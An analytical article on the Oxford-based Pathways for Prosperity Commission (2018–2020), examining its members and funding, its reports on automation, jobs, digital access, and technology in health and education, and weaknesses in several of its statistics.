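# The Pathways for Prosperity Commission on Technology and Inclusive Development, 2018–2020

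## Who set up the commission, who paid for it and how it worked

The Pathways for Prosperity Commission on Technology and Inclusive Development was a policy body at the University of Oxford that ran from January 2018 to January 2020. It studied how automation, artificial intelligence and digital services would affect poorer countries, and advised their governments on how to prepare. Oxford's school of public policy, the Blavatnik School of Government, founded and managed it, and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation paid for it. Its twelve commissioners included ministers, economists and heads of companies. It published four main reports, and its staff worked with several governments on national digital strategies.

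### The debate in January 2018

When the commission began, public discussion of technology and work was mostly about how many jobs machines would destroy. In a 2013 working paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated the share of jobs computers could take over, and other researchers adapted their method. The commission's *Charting Pathways for Inclusive Growth* (2018) reported that such estimates put 9% to 47% of jobs in rich countries, and up to two-thirds of jobs in developing ones, at high risk within a decade or two. The commission thought these figures misleading and argued against them at the start of its first report.

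It also thought the debate focused on the wrong countries. The Blavatnik School of Government wrote on its project page that most discussion dealt with rich economies, and that the little there was about poorer ones alternated between optimism and pessimism. *Tackling how new technologies can help the world's poorest* (Cheney, 2018) quotes Gargee Ghosh, the Gates Foundation's director of development policy and finance, complaining at a conference in April 2018 that people easily reduce the whole question to whether robots will take the job of a garment worker in Bangladesh.

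The co-chairs slightly oversimplified when, in the foreword to the commission's *The Digital Roadmap* (2019), they called the dominant view of January 2018 "defeatist". The World Bank had already published a hopeful but conditional view in its World Development Report for 2016, *Digital Dividends*, which was also one source of the two-thirds figure. The commission's *Digital Lives* (2018) drew on that report for the idea that technology brings benefits only alongside "analogue complements" such as working schools and health systems.

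The terms *inclusive growth* and *global value chain* recur in the commission's work. Inclusive growth is economic growth that creates better jobs and livelihoods, especially for people living in poverty. The definition doesn't specify how many jobs, how much better they must be or what share must go to the poor, so nobody can test a country against it without adding a measure. A global value chain is production split across countries, with each doing the stage it can do most cheaply or best. For example, a company might design a shirt in Europe and have it sewn in Bangladesh. The commission credits export manufacturing of this kind with much of the fall in poverty in East and Southeast Asia.

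*Business process outsourcing* (BPO) is office and customer-service work that an outside firm does for its clients, often from another country. Examples include call centres, data entry and insurance claims. In the Philippines, the industry, including IT services, employed about 1.3 million people. The *informal economy* is work and trade that is largely untaxed, unregulated and without legal protection, such as street trading, casual labour and much small farming. Even excluding farming, it accounted for 77% of employment in Eastern Africa and 87% in Western Africa.

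### Launch, money and members

The commission launched on 25 January 2018 at iHub, a centre for technology start-ups in Nairobi, while the World Economic Forum was meeting in Davos. In the press release, reproduced in tralac's *New Global Commission to examine how emerging technologies can benefit the poorest* (2018), the commission promised evidence and concrete policy recommendations for governments. The University of Oxford's *Global commission to examine how new technologies can benefit poorest* lists automation, artificial intelligence, 3D printing, energy generation and storage, and biotechnology as part of the remit, but most of the commission's later work was about digital technology.

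Quartz described the project as a $5 million study. It reported that the idea came from Melinda Gates, who worried that the world was losing its intellectual leaders and wanted a new generation, particularly from the global south.

The commission had three co-chairs: Gates, who was then co-chair of the foundation; Sri Mulyani Indrawati, Indonesia's finance minister and a former chief operating officer of the World Bank Group; and Strive Masiyiwa, the founder of Econet, a telecoms and technology group with operations and investments in more than 20 countries. Two economists, Stefan Dercon and Benno Ndulu, were both academic directors and commissioners. Dercon, an Oxford professor, had been chief economist of Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) until 2017, and Ndulu was a former governor of Tanzania's central bank. There were seven other commissioners.

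| Commissioner | Post in January 2018 | Post in November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Kamal Bhattacharya | Chief innovation officer, Safaricom (Kenyan telecoms company that runs the M-Pesa mobile-money service) | Chief executive, Mojochat (education technology) |
| Shanta Devarajan | Senior director for development economics, World Bank | Professor, Georgetown University |
| Sigrid Kaag | Dutch minister for foreign trade and development cooperation | Same |
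| Nadiem Makarim | Founder and chief executive, GO-JEK (Indonesian motorbike-taxi, delivery and payments platform) | Indonesian minister of education and culture |
| Maria Ramos | Chief executive, Barclays Africa Group (bank, later Absa) | Had left Absa |
| Daniela Rus | Director of the computer science and AI laboratory, MIT | Same |
| Shivani Siroya | Founder and chief executive, Tala (small loans through a smartphone app) | Same |

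Vera Songwe, head of the United Nations Economic Commission for Africa, later joined as an official observer. At the launch, five of the twelve commissioners held senior posts in companies. None of the twelve came from a trade union or an association of informal workers, even though the commission's first subject was jobs.

Dercon, Ndulu and Toby Phillips led the drafting of the reports, which the commissioners did not write. Phillips, a former Australian civil servant, was head of research and policy. Rafat Al-Akhali ran the secretariat in 2018. Elizabeth Stuart, who came from the Overseas Development Institute, a London think tank, was executive director by the end. The biographies in the commission's *'Inclusion ready' in a digital age* show a staff of eight.

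### How it gathered evidence

People outside the commission did much of its research. The commission's *Delivering Impact* (2020), a four-page note from the secretariat, counts 36 background papers, on subjects ranging from electronic health records in Kenya to the effect of mobile phones on inequality. Their authors did not have to agree with the commission. Dani Rodrik, an economist known for scepticism about globalisation, wrote the first paper in the series and doubted that new technologies would make it easier for poor countries to grow by exporting manufactures. The commission cited that view in its first report, but said it did not necessarily share it and recommended value chains as one of five routes.

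For the rest of its first year, the commission held workshops on financial technology in Nairobi, digital identification and education in New Delhi, e-government in Oxford and Abuja, agriculture in Kigali, and changes in the structure of the economy in Dar es Salaam and Jakarta. Researchers also carried out country studies of Tanzania and Indonesia between June and August 2018. By the end, the commission had thanked people in 34 places for their time. For *Digital Diplomacy*, a separate paper on governing technology, it surveyed more than 100 policymakers, entrepreneurs, academics and NGO staff.

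The quality of this evidence varies a good deal. *Digital Lives* uses survey data from seven countries in Africa and South Asia, drawn from random samples and weighted to match each national population. The weakest evidence comes from private interviews with companies the commission does not name, so readers cannot check it. *Charting Pathways* cites one of these, a large Indian holding company, as evidence that automation would spread slowly. The company said that artificial intelligence would need at least three to seven years to find even minor uses in its business.

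### The U-Report poll

To hear from young people, the commission used U-Report, a free, anonymous platform that UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, uses to send questions by text message, Facebook or Twitter. About 100,000 people took part. According to the commission's *Pathways Commission Partners with U-Report*, the poll was for people over 14 in thirteen countries: seven in Africa (Burundi, Chad, the Central African Republic, Ivory Coast, Liberia, Malawi and Zimbabwe), five in Asia (Bangladesh, Indonesia, Myanmar, Syria and Thailand) and Papua New Guinea. The commission asked respondents what careers they wanted, how likely they thought they were to get them, and why.

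Around 76% hoped for professional office work or a career in education, health or the public sector. In office work alone, 17% wanted a job and 11% had one. About four in five expected to reach their goal. Of the 19% who did not expect to, 47% blamed lack of access to education, 21% their limited social networks and 10% a shortage of jobs. Among all respondents, roughly one in eleven named education as the obstacle and one in fifty named a shortage of jobs.

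The 100,000 respondents were not a random sample, because they chose to take part. People had joined a platform and then decided to answer, and the commission invited others to take part by sending the word "WORK" through Facebook Messenger. In a random sample of that size, the 76% would lie within about 0.3 percentage points of the true figure 19 times out of 20, but adding respondents does not remove the bias from self-selection. Suppose half of a country's young people resemble U-Report's users and 76% of them want such careers, while only 50% of the other half do. The true figure is 63%, but a poll of a million users would still give 76%.

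In the seven countries covered by the commission's own *Digital Lives* research, people with secondary education were three times as likely to have used the internet as people with no formal schooling. Women, rural people, the poor and the less educated were less likely ever to have sent a text message, even if they owned a phone. A poll by text and social media will therefore tend to miss the people with the least schooling, who are probably also the least likely to be planning on an office career.

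The countries were also unevenly represented. Ivory Coast alone had supplied some 13,000 respondents while the poll was still open, far more than its share of the thirteen countries' young people, and the commission mentions no reweighting. The commission was pleased with the 93% response rate there, which shows only how many of the people U-Report asked replied. In a results paper for a poll in the Philippines, UNICEF (2025) warned that U-Report polls do not give statistically significant results and that it cannot verify the ages people enter.

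The evidence supports a modest conclusion, that tens of thousands of young people in these countries want professional work and most of them expect to get it. The gap between the jobs they want and their current jobs is weaker evidence of frustration than the commission suggested, because a sixteen-year-old who hopes to be an accountant would not be one yet. Young people at workshops in Tanzania and Indonesia in July and August 2018 also complained that schools taught skills employers did not want, which gives some independent support on that point.

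### What it published

- October 2018: *Charting Pathways for Inclusive Growth*, on automation, growth and jobs, and *Digital Lives*, on who uses phones and the internet in poorer countries and who does not.
- May 2019: *Positive Disruption*, on health and education.
- 13 November 2019: *The Digital Roadmap*, the final report, and the Digital Manifesto, a ten-step guide based on it. Gates and Masiyiwa launched the manifesto in Nairobi, as The East African reported in *Digital manifesto to bridge access gap, end exclusion* (2019).
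- January 2020: the commission closed, and the school carried its work on in a new programme, Digital Pathways at Oxford.

The secretariat counted almost 12,500 downloads of the reports by the close.

### Commissioners' business interests

Melinda Gates co-chaired both the commission and the foundation that funded it. Nobody hid this, but it meant that the funder was not at arm's length from the commission.

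The commercial ties are less obvious to a reader. *Charting Pathways* uses Tala's loans as an example of a service that reaches informal workers, and presents GO-JEK, with more than a million motorbike drivers, as a platform that brings efficiency gains to drivers and customers. The list of members at the front of the report gives Siroya's job at Tala and Makarim's at GO-JEK, but the passages on the two companies don't mention the connection. They also cite no study of GO-JEK, and the evidence that drivers gain from such platforms comes from research on Uber in Mexico. The same passage presents Safaricom's M-Pesa as a prime example. Bhattacharya's tie to Safaricom is harder still to spot, because Bhattacharya had left the company by then and the list gives only the new job.

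Some of the commission's policy advice is also relevant to these companies. It warned against taxing digital services merely because the tax is easy to collect, citing a tax on motorbike-taxi drivers who register with platforms. *The Digital Roadmap* recommended that governments let non-banks run payment systems, a business GO-JEK was in, and consider incentives or rules to make mobile operators serve the poorest. Masiyiwa had an interest in the latter because Econet is a telecoms group, though such rules could cost an operator money as easily as earn it. An economist with no stake in any of these firms might well give the same advice.

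*Digital Lives* discloses more, at least about Tala. Its acknowledgements state that the company shared customer data and that its chief executive was a commissioner, and a note under one chart warns that Tala's clients do not represent the population of the Philippines. The report also includes a finding unflattering to Tala, that the company was reaching better-educated people in Kenya, where 84% of its customers had secondary education, compared with 62% of smartphone owners. An endnote about Indonesia's motorbike platforms mentions GO-JEK but not Makarim's seat on the commission.

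No conflict-of-interest policy, record of recusals or published objection has come to light, so all this is an observation from the documents, not a charge anyone made at the time. Stuart, the executive director, saw the business experience as a strength, and wrote in *In the Global South, the Digital Revolution is not just about the tech* (2019) that the commissioners knew the practical politics of reform. Stuart counted company founders among them, along with a minister and a former central banker.

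These ties also affect how much weight to give the commission's account of its own influence. In *Delivering Impact*, the secretariat quotes praise from DFID, where Dercon had been chief economist, and from the Dutch embassy in Benin, when Kaag was a Dutch minister. It also reports that the World Bank, Devarajan's former employer, was using the commission's work. The praise may be deserved, but these institutions had reasons to be friendly.

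## The 2018 report on automation and jobs

*Charting Pathways for Inclusive Growth*, the commission's first main report, argued to governments in poorer countries that the well-known forecasts of mass job losses were a bad guide to policy. It also argued that digital technology would open new ways to grow, even if fewer countries could follow East Asia into export manufacturing. The evidence for the first argument is much stronger than the evidence for the second.

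### How the forecasts produce their numbers

Most of the forecasts are based on one calculation. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 occupations in the United States. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They described every occupation with nine scores from a US government database, for qualities such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They then fitted a Gaussian process classifier to the 70 labelled occupations and used it to score all 702. This classifier is a statistical method that gives a new case a probability based on how closely it resembles the labelled ones. The occupations that scored above 70% accounted for about 47% of US employment.

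Suppose a country has 100 workers: 45 clerks with a score of 0.9, 25 cooks with 0.6 and 30 nurses with 0.05. The method classes 45% of the country's jobs as high-risk. That figure stays the same if clerks' wages halve or the software costs ten times as much, because the calculation includes neither wages nor software costs. It also counts every clerk's whole job as high-risk, even if software could do only some of the tasks.

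The Pathways for Prosperity Commission misreported Frey and Osborne's 47% figure as covering the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, when they had studied only the United States. On its web page, the commission then rounded the figure up to half of all jobs in OECD countries. The error is awkward in a chapter about misleading numbers, but it doesn't weaken the argument much.

Estimates of the share of jobs at risk from automation depend heavily on the method used. Lees (2019), in *When the factory doors close, which windows (of opportunity) remain open?*, a background paper for the commission, cites a later estimate by Frey and others that put 65% to 85% of jobs in African countries at risk. Other researchers broke occupations down into tasks and got 2% to 8% for low- and middle-income countries. The commission's Stefan Dercon doubted the high figures, and in *Dr Pangloss and Mr Ludd*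 (2018) he asked whether anyone else had found it impossible to believe the World Bank's figure of 85% for Ethiopia.

### The commission's three objections

The commission argued that firms automate only when it is profitable, which may be long after it becomes possible. It also argued that automation lowers prices, so people buy more and the firm may need more workers. People who lose work in one industry, it added, can find it in another. Frey and Osborne had themselves warned that the pace of automation would depend on factors they had left out.

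The commission used the spinning jenny, an 18th-century machine that let one worker do the spinning of eight, to show that profit affects whether a technology is adopted. In 1790 England had 20,000 jennies and France had 900, although both had access to the technology and France had far more people. The machine was much more profitable in England because wages were higher and capital was cheaper there.

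A modern example is Adidas, which opened highly automated "Speedfactories" in Germany and the United States. According to Lees, they would make about a million pairs of shoes a year, compared with the 360 million the company sold, and would create some 160 jobs while eliminating about 1,000 in Vietnam. Lees found little sign that factories were generally returning to rich countries. About 2% of German manufacturers brought work home between 2010 and 2012, while four times as many moved work abroad. However, the surveys behind these figures predate the latest robots, and counting returning factories leaves out those that never move abroad. When wages rose in China, manufacturers there preferred to invest in better machines rather than move to cheaper countries.

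The best-known example of rising demand comes from American banks. The number of cash machines quadrupled in the 1990s, yet the country had 10% more bank tellers in 2010 than in 1980. But total US employment grew faster over those thirty years, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce.

The commission's African example is a Tanzanian knitwear company that bought a laser cutter. It lost about 15 jobs in cutting but added about 300 in stitching, because it could now cut far more cloth. The company is probably A to Z Textile Mills in Arusha, since the commission took the example from Banga's research and *Digitalisation and the Future of Manufacturing in Africa* (Banga, 2018) lists that factory as a case study. *How to create African factory jobs responsibly* (Hoque, 2018) gives slightly different figures for A to Z, where the laser cutter replaced about 25 manual cutters and needed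 17 people to run it. Hoque also reports that demand for stitchers rose, but gives no number.

If A to Z is the same firm, the laser cutter may not account for all of the 300 jobs. A to Z had over 7,000 employees, and foreign aid agencies supported its production of mosquito nets and storage bags, so orders could have grown for other reasons. By contrast, the commission also reported that Mohammadi Fashion Sweaters in Dhaka had replaced about 500 workers with robots since 2012.

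The commission relied mainly on US history for its evidence on the economy as a whole. American factory workers became eight times more productive over 70 years and manufacturing's share of jobs fell steadily, but the share of adults in work rose slightly. Women's entry into paid work explains much of that rise, so the figures don't isolate the effect of machines. The commission also compared 123 countries and found no relationship between output per hour and the share of people in work. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because most people in a country without unemployment benefits have to do some kind of work. It also doesn't measure the quality of jobs, which the commission aimed to improve.

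The report found that services' share of employment grew more than manufacturing's in Bangladesh, Indonesia and Vietnam between 1991 and 2017, even though manufacturing was driving growth. Extreme poverty in Bangladesh fell from 44.2% to 14.8% over roughly the same period. The commission concluded that most of the benefits of a growing industry can occur outside its factories.

The report acknowledged that such changes were painful. During the first 60 years of Britain's Industrial Revolution, real wages stagnated while the incomes of the top 5% more than doubled. Workers who lost their livelihoods early in that period might never have seen wages recover.

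### When a robot becomes cheaper than a Kenyan worker

The commission used furniture-making in Kenya to illustrate the gap between where automation is possible and where it is profitable. The figures come from a 2018 briefing paper by Karishma Banga and Dirk Willem te Velde for the Overseas Development Institute (ODI). They compared the hourly cost of running a robot with an hourly wage and projected both forward. In their projections, wages rise and robot costs fall until a robot becomes cheaper than a worker.

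| Comparison | Year the robot becomes cheaper |
|---|---|
| US robot and US worker | 2023 |
| US robot and Kenyan worker | 2033 |
| Kenyan robot and Kenyan worker | 2034 |

The commission explained its assumptions in an endnote. Robot costs come from American data, with 20% added for Kenya because capital and energy cost more there. The Kenyan hourly wage is a year's pay in the furniture industry divided by 2,000 hours. That pay grew by 7.5% a year from 2012 to 2016, and the calculation also allows for productivity growth of 1.7% a year.

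The 2034 estimate is sensitive to wage growth. At 7.5% a year, pay in 2034 would be about 3.7 times its 2016 level. At 5%, it would reach that level in about 2043. Robots would keep getting cheaper in the meantime, so they would become cheaper than Kenyan labour somewhat before 2043, but still several years after 2034. The 7.5% figure also includes inflation. If Kenyan prices rise quickly and the shilling falls against the dollar, the cost of Kenyan labour to a foreign buyer will rise more slowly than the wage figures suggest. The commission called the findings suggestive at best, which seems right.

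Banga makes clear in *Using digital technology to become globally competitive* that the comparison uses formal wages. Workshops that pay informal workers less would have longer.

The same figures can sound reassuring or alarming, depending on how they are presented. The commission marked 2023 and 2034 on its chart, under a heading about how long robots would take to become competitive in Africa. ODI opened its press release with 2033, when robots in the United States would become cheaper than Kenyan workers, and te Velde called it "overly optimistic" to think that the high cost of robots would protect poorer countries. The 2033 date matters more to exporters, because American buyers can choose between robots at home and workers in Kenya. Whether the date is 2033 or 2034, Kenya had about 15 years from 2018. The "decade" that Banga and te Velde mention is the lag between the United States and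 Kenya.

### Three falling costs and five pathways

To explain where new jobs might come from, the commission sorted technologies by the cost they reduce. *Production* costs fall when the same inputs produce more, as with the spinning jenny or a better seed. *Exchange* costs fall when it becomes cheaper to move goods, send money or match a buyer with a seller. Shipping containers reduced these costs in the 20th century, and phone platforms do so now. *Networking* costs are the costs of working closely with other people. Firms cluster in expensive cities because of these costs, which good video links may reduce.

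The commission thought earlier globalisation had depended mostly on cheaper exchange. Dercon explained in his own article that a company could fax a sewing pattern to Bangladesh but could not design a product with a team there. If networking became cheap too, poorer countries could sell more complicated work. The commission derived five possible routes to inclusive growth from this framework.

| Pathway | Main cost that falls | What the commission expected |
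|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | Production and exchange | Higher yields, and better prices for farmers through cheaper logistics and market information |
| Complex manufacturing | Networking and exchange of information | Managers and engineers run distant factories by remote control and video |
| Traded services | Networking | Workers in poorer countries sell design, accountancy or health support abroad |
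| Linking informal to formal work | Exchange | Phone platforms connect informal workers to customers, payments and loans |
| Connected domestic markets | Exchange and networking | Firms trade across their own region and learn foreign methods without having to export |

The evidence is best for technologies that were already in use. Mobile phones let fishermen in Kerala, in southern India, find out where their catch would sell for the most. Their profits rose by 8% and consumers paid 4% less. An African soil-mapping service cut the cost of a sample from $70 to $2. For traded services, the commission cited India, which had more than 30% of the world market in outsourced business services.

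The case for complex manufacturing has the weakest support. The commission described remote maintenance and virtual reality, but named no poor country that had used them to enter a more advanced industry. It expected this kind of manufacturing to remain inclusive largely because factories would still need cleaners, caterers and sales staff. That may be true, but these jobs would employ far fewer people than a garment industry does.

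The commission was also cautious about farming. It argued that if automation makes manufactured goods cheaper, crops become relatively more valuable, and that work such as fruit picking is hard to automate. But it doubted that agriculture alone could transform an economy, and admitted that farms could absorb only a limited number of additional workers.

The report applied the framework to Indonesia and Tanzania. For Indonesia it suggested complex manufacturing, domestic integration and links between informal and formal work. For Tanzania it suggested the same, but with agriculture in place of manufacturing, although Tanzania's own five-year plan concentrated on manufacturing. It suggested traded services for neither country, which is odd because it thought they might transform economies as factory exports once had.

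The commission deliberately chose not to produce another forecast, so it did not estimate how many jobs the five pathways might create. But its main criticism of existing forecasts was that they counted only job losses, and readers who accept that criticism have no estimate of job gains to compare with those losses.

Lippolis anticipated this difficulty in another background paper, *Making Sense of New Technologies and Jobs in Developing Countries*. Lippolis agreed that further attempts to count jobs at risk held little promise and preferred reports with a broader economic view, but thought those reports also needed firmer research behind them. Dercon more or less accepted the point at the launch. Devex's *How developing countries can capitalize on technological change* reports that Dercon admitted the work involved some speculation and said this was not "the most comfortable place for an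 academic to be in".

### Rodrik's case against the optimism

The most serious challenge came from the commission's own research programme. In *New Technologies, Global Value Chains, and the Developing Economies*, Rodrik (2018) argued that cheaper phones and banking are welcome but can't replace productive jobs, because people need incomes to pay for these goods and services.

Rodrik gave three reasons why manufacturing had worked so well for poor countries. They could copy factory methods fairly easily, sell to the whole world, and hire people with little schooling. A government could therefore start growth by getting a few things right and leave harder reforms for later. Rodrik thought new technology had weakened the first and third advantages. Robots and 3D printing replace unskilled labour, which poor countries have plenty of, and raise demand for skilled labour, which they lack.

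Trade data added to Rodrik's doubts. Global value chains had stopped expanding around 2011. In Ethiopia, the number of jobs supported by a given value of exports fell from 243 to 110 between 2004 and 2011. Part of such a fall could be good news, since more productive firms need fewer workers for the same output. But export-related jobs also halved as a share of all Ethiopian employment, which is harder to see as good news.

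Rodrik also wrote that the standard advice for benefiting from value chains, to improve schools, transport and business conditions, was "akin to saying development requires development". The commission told governments to invest in electricity, internet access, education and digital skills, and assumed peace, stability and competent government. Its recommendations are open to the same objection, because a country that had all of these would already be well on its way to development.

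Dercon's point about the fax machine partly answers this. If manufacturing succeeded because it was the only work that firms could send abroad, better communications should let services succeed too. Dercon also had reason to doubt that factory jobs were special. Hoque describes an experiment by Dercon and Christopher Blattman, which had found that such jobs were not an "escalator out of poverty".

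But cheap communication doesn't give people the skills they need. Someone who has left a farm with four years of schooling can learn to run a sewing machine, but can't easily become an accountant. The commission accepted that new service exports would begin with professional work, and expected the firms supplying it to provide jobs for less skilled people. Whether this pathway is inclusive therefore depends heavily on how many such jobs each accountant or engineer supports, and the commission gave no figure. Lees noted that educated young people were also the main users of online job sites.

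Phone platforms reach poorer people. The commission claimed that in developing countries these platforms make work more formal, because a driver with a digital record is easier to tax and to connect to social protection. But the government still has to offer that protection, and the platform has to share its data. The commission recognised that the value of formal status depends on the services that come with it.

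Shanta Devarajan, who was both a commissioner and the World Bank's acting chief economist, received the report more warmly. In Brookings' *The future of inclusive growth*, Devarajan compared it with the Bank's World Development Report for 2019, *The Changing Nature of Work*, and disclosed a role in both. Devarajan found them complementary: the commission showed how technology could raise poorer people's incomes, while the Bank wanted social protection that did not depend on having a formal employer. Devarajan repeated the bank-teller figures without questioning them, but cautioned that firms adopt labour-saving machines to raise profits, and that inequality grows if those profits come at workers' expense. Devarajan thought both reports could have said more about this.

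### The change of tone on manufacturing

In October 2018 the commission still presented manufacturing as a source of growth and jobs for poor countries, although it wasn't sure how many newcomers could repeat Asia's success. Three months later, Lees advised African countries to build up traditional manufacturing while the opportunity lasted. By November 2019 the commission was gloomier, and wrote in its final report, *The Digital Roadmap*, that the manufacturing route "is closing".

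This was a change of emphasis more than a reversal, since the doubts were already there in 2018, but it matters for a government choosing a strategy. A country with 15 years to build factories might reasonably put them first, while one that believes the opportunity is disappearing would put more into services and its home market. The news that month was mixed, as Adidas announced that it would close both of its Speedfactories and use some of their methods at suppliers in Asia.

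### Writing, design and analysis after generative AI

As manufacturing looked less promising, services became more important. The commission expected artificial intelligence to take over routine outsourced work, such as simple call-centre queries. It predicted that clients would then pay more for empathy, judgement and creativity, and that outsourcing would broaden into graphic design, writing and analysis. It thought this was already happening on Upwork and Fiverr, two websites where clients hire freelancers. A leading Indian outsourcing company also told the commission to expect continued job growth for people with a range of skills.

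Generative AI has undermined the reasoning behind that prediction. Models that produce text, images and code can now do much of the everyday writing, design and data analysis that clients used to send to freelancers. The commission was right that routine customer service was exposed to automation, but it underestimated the risk to creative office work.

That doesn't settle what happens to jobs, for the reasons the commission gave in its objections to Frey and Osborne. But its argument about profitability is little reassurance here. Low wages protect a Kenyan furniture worker for a while because a robot is expensive to buy and run. A client who wants a product description doesn't need a robot or a factory, and can get a draft from a model for far less than any freelancer could live on.

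The argument about demand is more promising. A shop that once paid for ten product descriptions may want a thousand if they are cheap, and may pay someone to check them. Freelancers can use the same tools to serve more clients. But if AI cuts the time a job takes from two hours to 15 minutes, clients must order eight times as much work to keep freelancers' total hours the same. Some of the new work may go to people in the client's own office, which would help total employment but not the country that lost the contracts.

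Remote healthcare and companionship for older people, two of the commission's examples, are less exposed to automation because some customers will want a person even when a machine can give a good answer. But an export industry based on these services alone would be narrower than one based on the mix of writing, design, analysis and care that the commission had in mind in 2018.

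## The 2019 Digital Roadmap and the reports behind it

Most of the five growth pathways depend on ordinary people being able to use phones and the internet for more than calls. The commission examined whether they can in *Digital Lives* (2018). *Positive Disruption* (2019) then covered technology in health and education. The commission drew on both reports for the 26 recommendations in *The Digital Roadmap*, published in November 2019.

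### Why people with a signal stay offline

For *Digital Lives*, the commission analysed a 2017 survey of people in Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda, Nigeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and India. Almost everyone had made a mobile call, but fewer than a third had ever used the internet and only 23% had used a digital financial service. Mobile networks already reached about 80% of people even in low-income countries, so lack of coverage could not explain most of this gap. The commission considered price, skills and social norms more important.

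A smartphone cost people below the poverty line in India or Tanzania at least two months' income. By the commission's figures, which adjust for local living costs, 500 megabytes of data cost $0.35 in Madagascar and $81 in Guinea-Bissau. Almost two-thirds of Ghanaian adolescents named the cost of handsets and data as their main obstacle.

Schooling matters because most phone functions require reading, and more than half of all websites were in English. Some illiterate women in India knew that the green button answered a call but had to ask relatives to make calls for them. In the seven countries, people with tertiary education were almost six times as likely to have used the internet as people with no formal schooling.

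Women were almost 40% less likely than men to have used the internet, even after the commission allowed for age, education, poverty and location. It attributed the remaining gap to social norms. In India, for example, families may see a phone as a threat to an unmarried girl's reputation, and wives often limit their own use to save the household money. Women on an Indonesian island said some husbands would not let their wives own a phone. One woman there used her $30 phone to check a seller's claims about a pig.

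The statistical evidence on norms is indirect. The survey classed people as poor if they lived on less than $1.90 a day per person, which shows little about who controls the money at home. Price could therefore still explain some of the gap between men and women. The interviews make the commission's explanation plausible, but they don't show how much of the gap it accounts for.

The commission also warned that more use is not always better. Many Kenyans used mobile money to gamble, and a study of poorer Colombians found that internet access shifted their spending from essentials such as food towards more conspicuous purchases.

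### Technology in clinics and classrooms

In the Pathways for Prosperity Commission's *Positive Disruption* (2019), the authors set out four principles for governments and funders:

- Use technology only where it is a cost-effective answer to a problem somebody has identified.
- Pay attention to content, data and the connections between people, and not just to hardware.
- Agree common data standards before collecting data in bulk.
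- Design from the start for people whom services usually miss.

The case for the first two comes largely from failures. Peru gave pupils laptops without training teachers to use them, and mathematics and reading scores did not improve. In a large randomised trial in China, computer equipment alone had no effect on learning, but it helped when teachers built it into their lessons. An advanced tuberculosis test does not help patients who never return for their medicine.

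The commission's main example of a whole health system improving is Ethiopia, where deaths of children under five fell by 73% between 1987 and 2017, from 214 to 58.5 per 1,000. Nigeria had almost seven times as many qualified frontline health workers in 2009, but its child mortality fell by only 52%. The commission credited Ethiopia's combined work on health posts, laboratories, drug supplies and sanitation, even though the country still treated only 27% of pneumonia cases. Comparing two countries can't establish the cause. Digital technology also played a small part in Ethiopia's progress, so the example supports the commission's advice to look beyond the clinic more than it supports the use of any particular device.

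The commission was hopeful about technology that would tailor lessons and treatment to each person, or bring specialists to remote areas by video. But it acknowledged that most careful evaluations covered only small pilots.

### The 38% gain in mathematics

One of those pilots, Mindspark, produced the most striking number in both 2019 reports. It is Indian learning software that tests pupils continually and gives each one exercises at their own level. The commission wrote in *The Digital Roadmap* that Mindspark had helped to raise mathematics scores by 38% in less than five months. The trial behind the claim found a large effect, but the 38% figure does not describe it correctly.

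*Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2017) describes a lottery among 619 pupils recruited from state middle schools in Delhi. About half won free places at after-school centres, which opened six days a week. Each session consisted of 45 minutes on the software and 45 minutes with a teaching assistant in a group of 12 to 15. After four and a half months, the researchers compared winners' and losers' scores on independent paper tests. They included all the winners regardless of attendance, which averaged 58%.

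In the published version, Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian (2019) estimated that winning raised scores by 0.37 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.23 in Hindi. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations moves an average pupil ahead of about 64% of the group.

On a test with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations is 7.4 marks, a rise of about 15% rather than 37% or 38%. For it to be 37%, the standard deviation would have to equal the average, which would be very unusual for a school test. The commission may have mistaken standard deviations for percentages, since its endnote in *Positive Disruption* cites the trial without explaining the figure. It could fairly have made the more impressive-sounding claim that winners made about twice as much progress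 in mathematics as losers over the period.

The gain also had limits that the commission left out. Winners improved in mathematics only on questions below their grade level. *Disrupting Education?*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre whose education initiative funded the trial, reports no effect on school mathematics exams. This makes sense because the average sixth-grader was about two and a half grades behind and the software taught pupils at the level they had reached. But a ministry that judged the programme by exam results would have concluded it had failed.

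The trial cannot separate the effect of the software from the effects of the small groups and the extra hours. Muralidharan and colleagues thought the software produced most of the effect, because a longer after-school tutoring programme in Delhi without it had no effect. The commission quoted a cost of $2 per pupil per year, but this is a projection for about 1,000 schools. The centres in the trial cost about $15 per pupil per month. A programme at the lower price would presumably have little money for teaching assistants. J-PAL describes a separate randomised trial of Mindspark inside government classrooms in Rajasthan, which is closer to what the commission had in mind.

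### Five priorities and 26 recommendations

*The Digital Roadmap* has five priorities, starting with the digital compact.

| Priority | Recommendations | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Digital compact | 2 | A shared national plan, led from the centre of government |
| People | 7 | Training, open government, data protection, social protection |
| Digital essentials | 6 | Identification, payments, investment in start-ups |
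| Access for everyone | 6 | Data prices, spectrum licences, products for poor people, gender norms |
| Governance | 5 | Public services, flexible regulation, cooperation between countries |

Some of the recommendations are little more than good intentions. One is that companies should look for opportunities to create useful digital products for the poorest, but it includes no new reason for them to do so. Others describe what a government would change and why that should work.

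The commission reported that vocational courses had modest effects, if any, on employment and wages, and that South African funding went to accredited courses that did not match employers' needs. It advised governments to use accreditation and subsidies to keep courses up to date, and asked firms to provide apprenticeships in large numbers. Yet it found that most workplaces offered no training. A firm that trains people may lose them to a rival that doesn't, and the commission relied mainly on the digital compact to overcome this problem.

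### Paying for people who cannot afford data

The argument about access starts from the commission's calculation that 2.93 billion people in developing countries, 80% of the total, lived within reach of a 3G mobile signal, but only 1.14 billion, or about 30%, had ever used the internet. If nearly all of those users lived within reach of a signal, about 1.8 billion people had a signal but had never gone online, compared with roughly 700 million who had no signal. Building more masts would not be enough to connect those 1.8 billion people.

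The data came from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations telecommunications agency, in 2019, so they describe the problem as the commission saw it then. Ministries and regulators had reported much of the data themselves. The totals imply a population of only about 3.7 billion, so the commission probably excluded better-off developing countries such as China.

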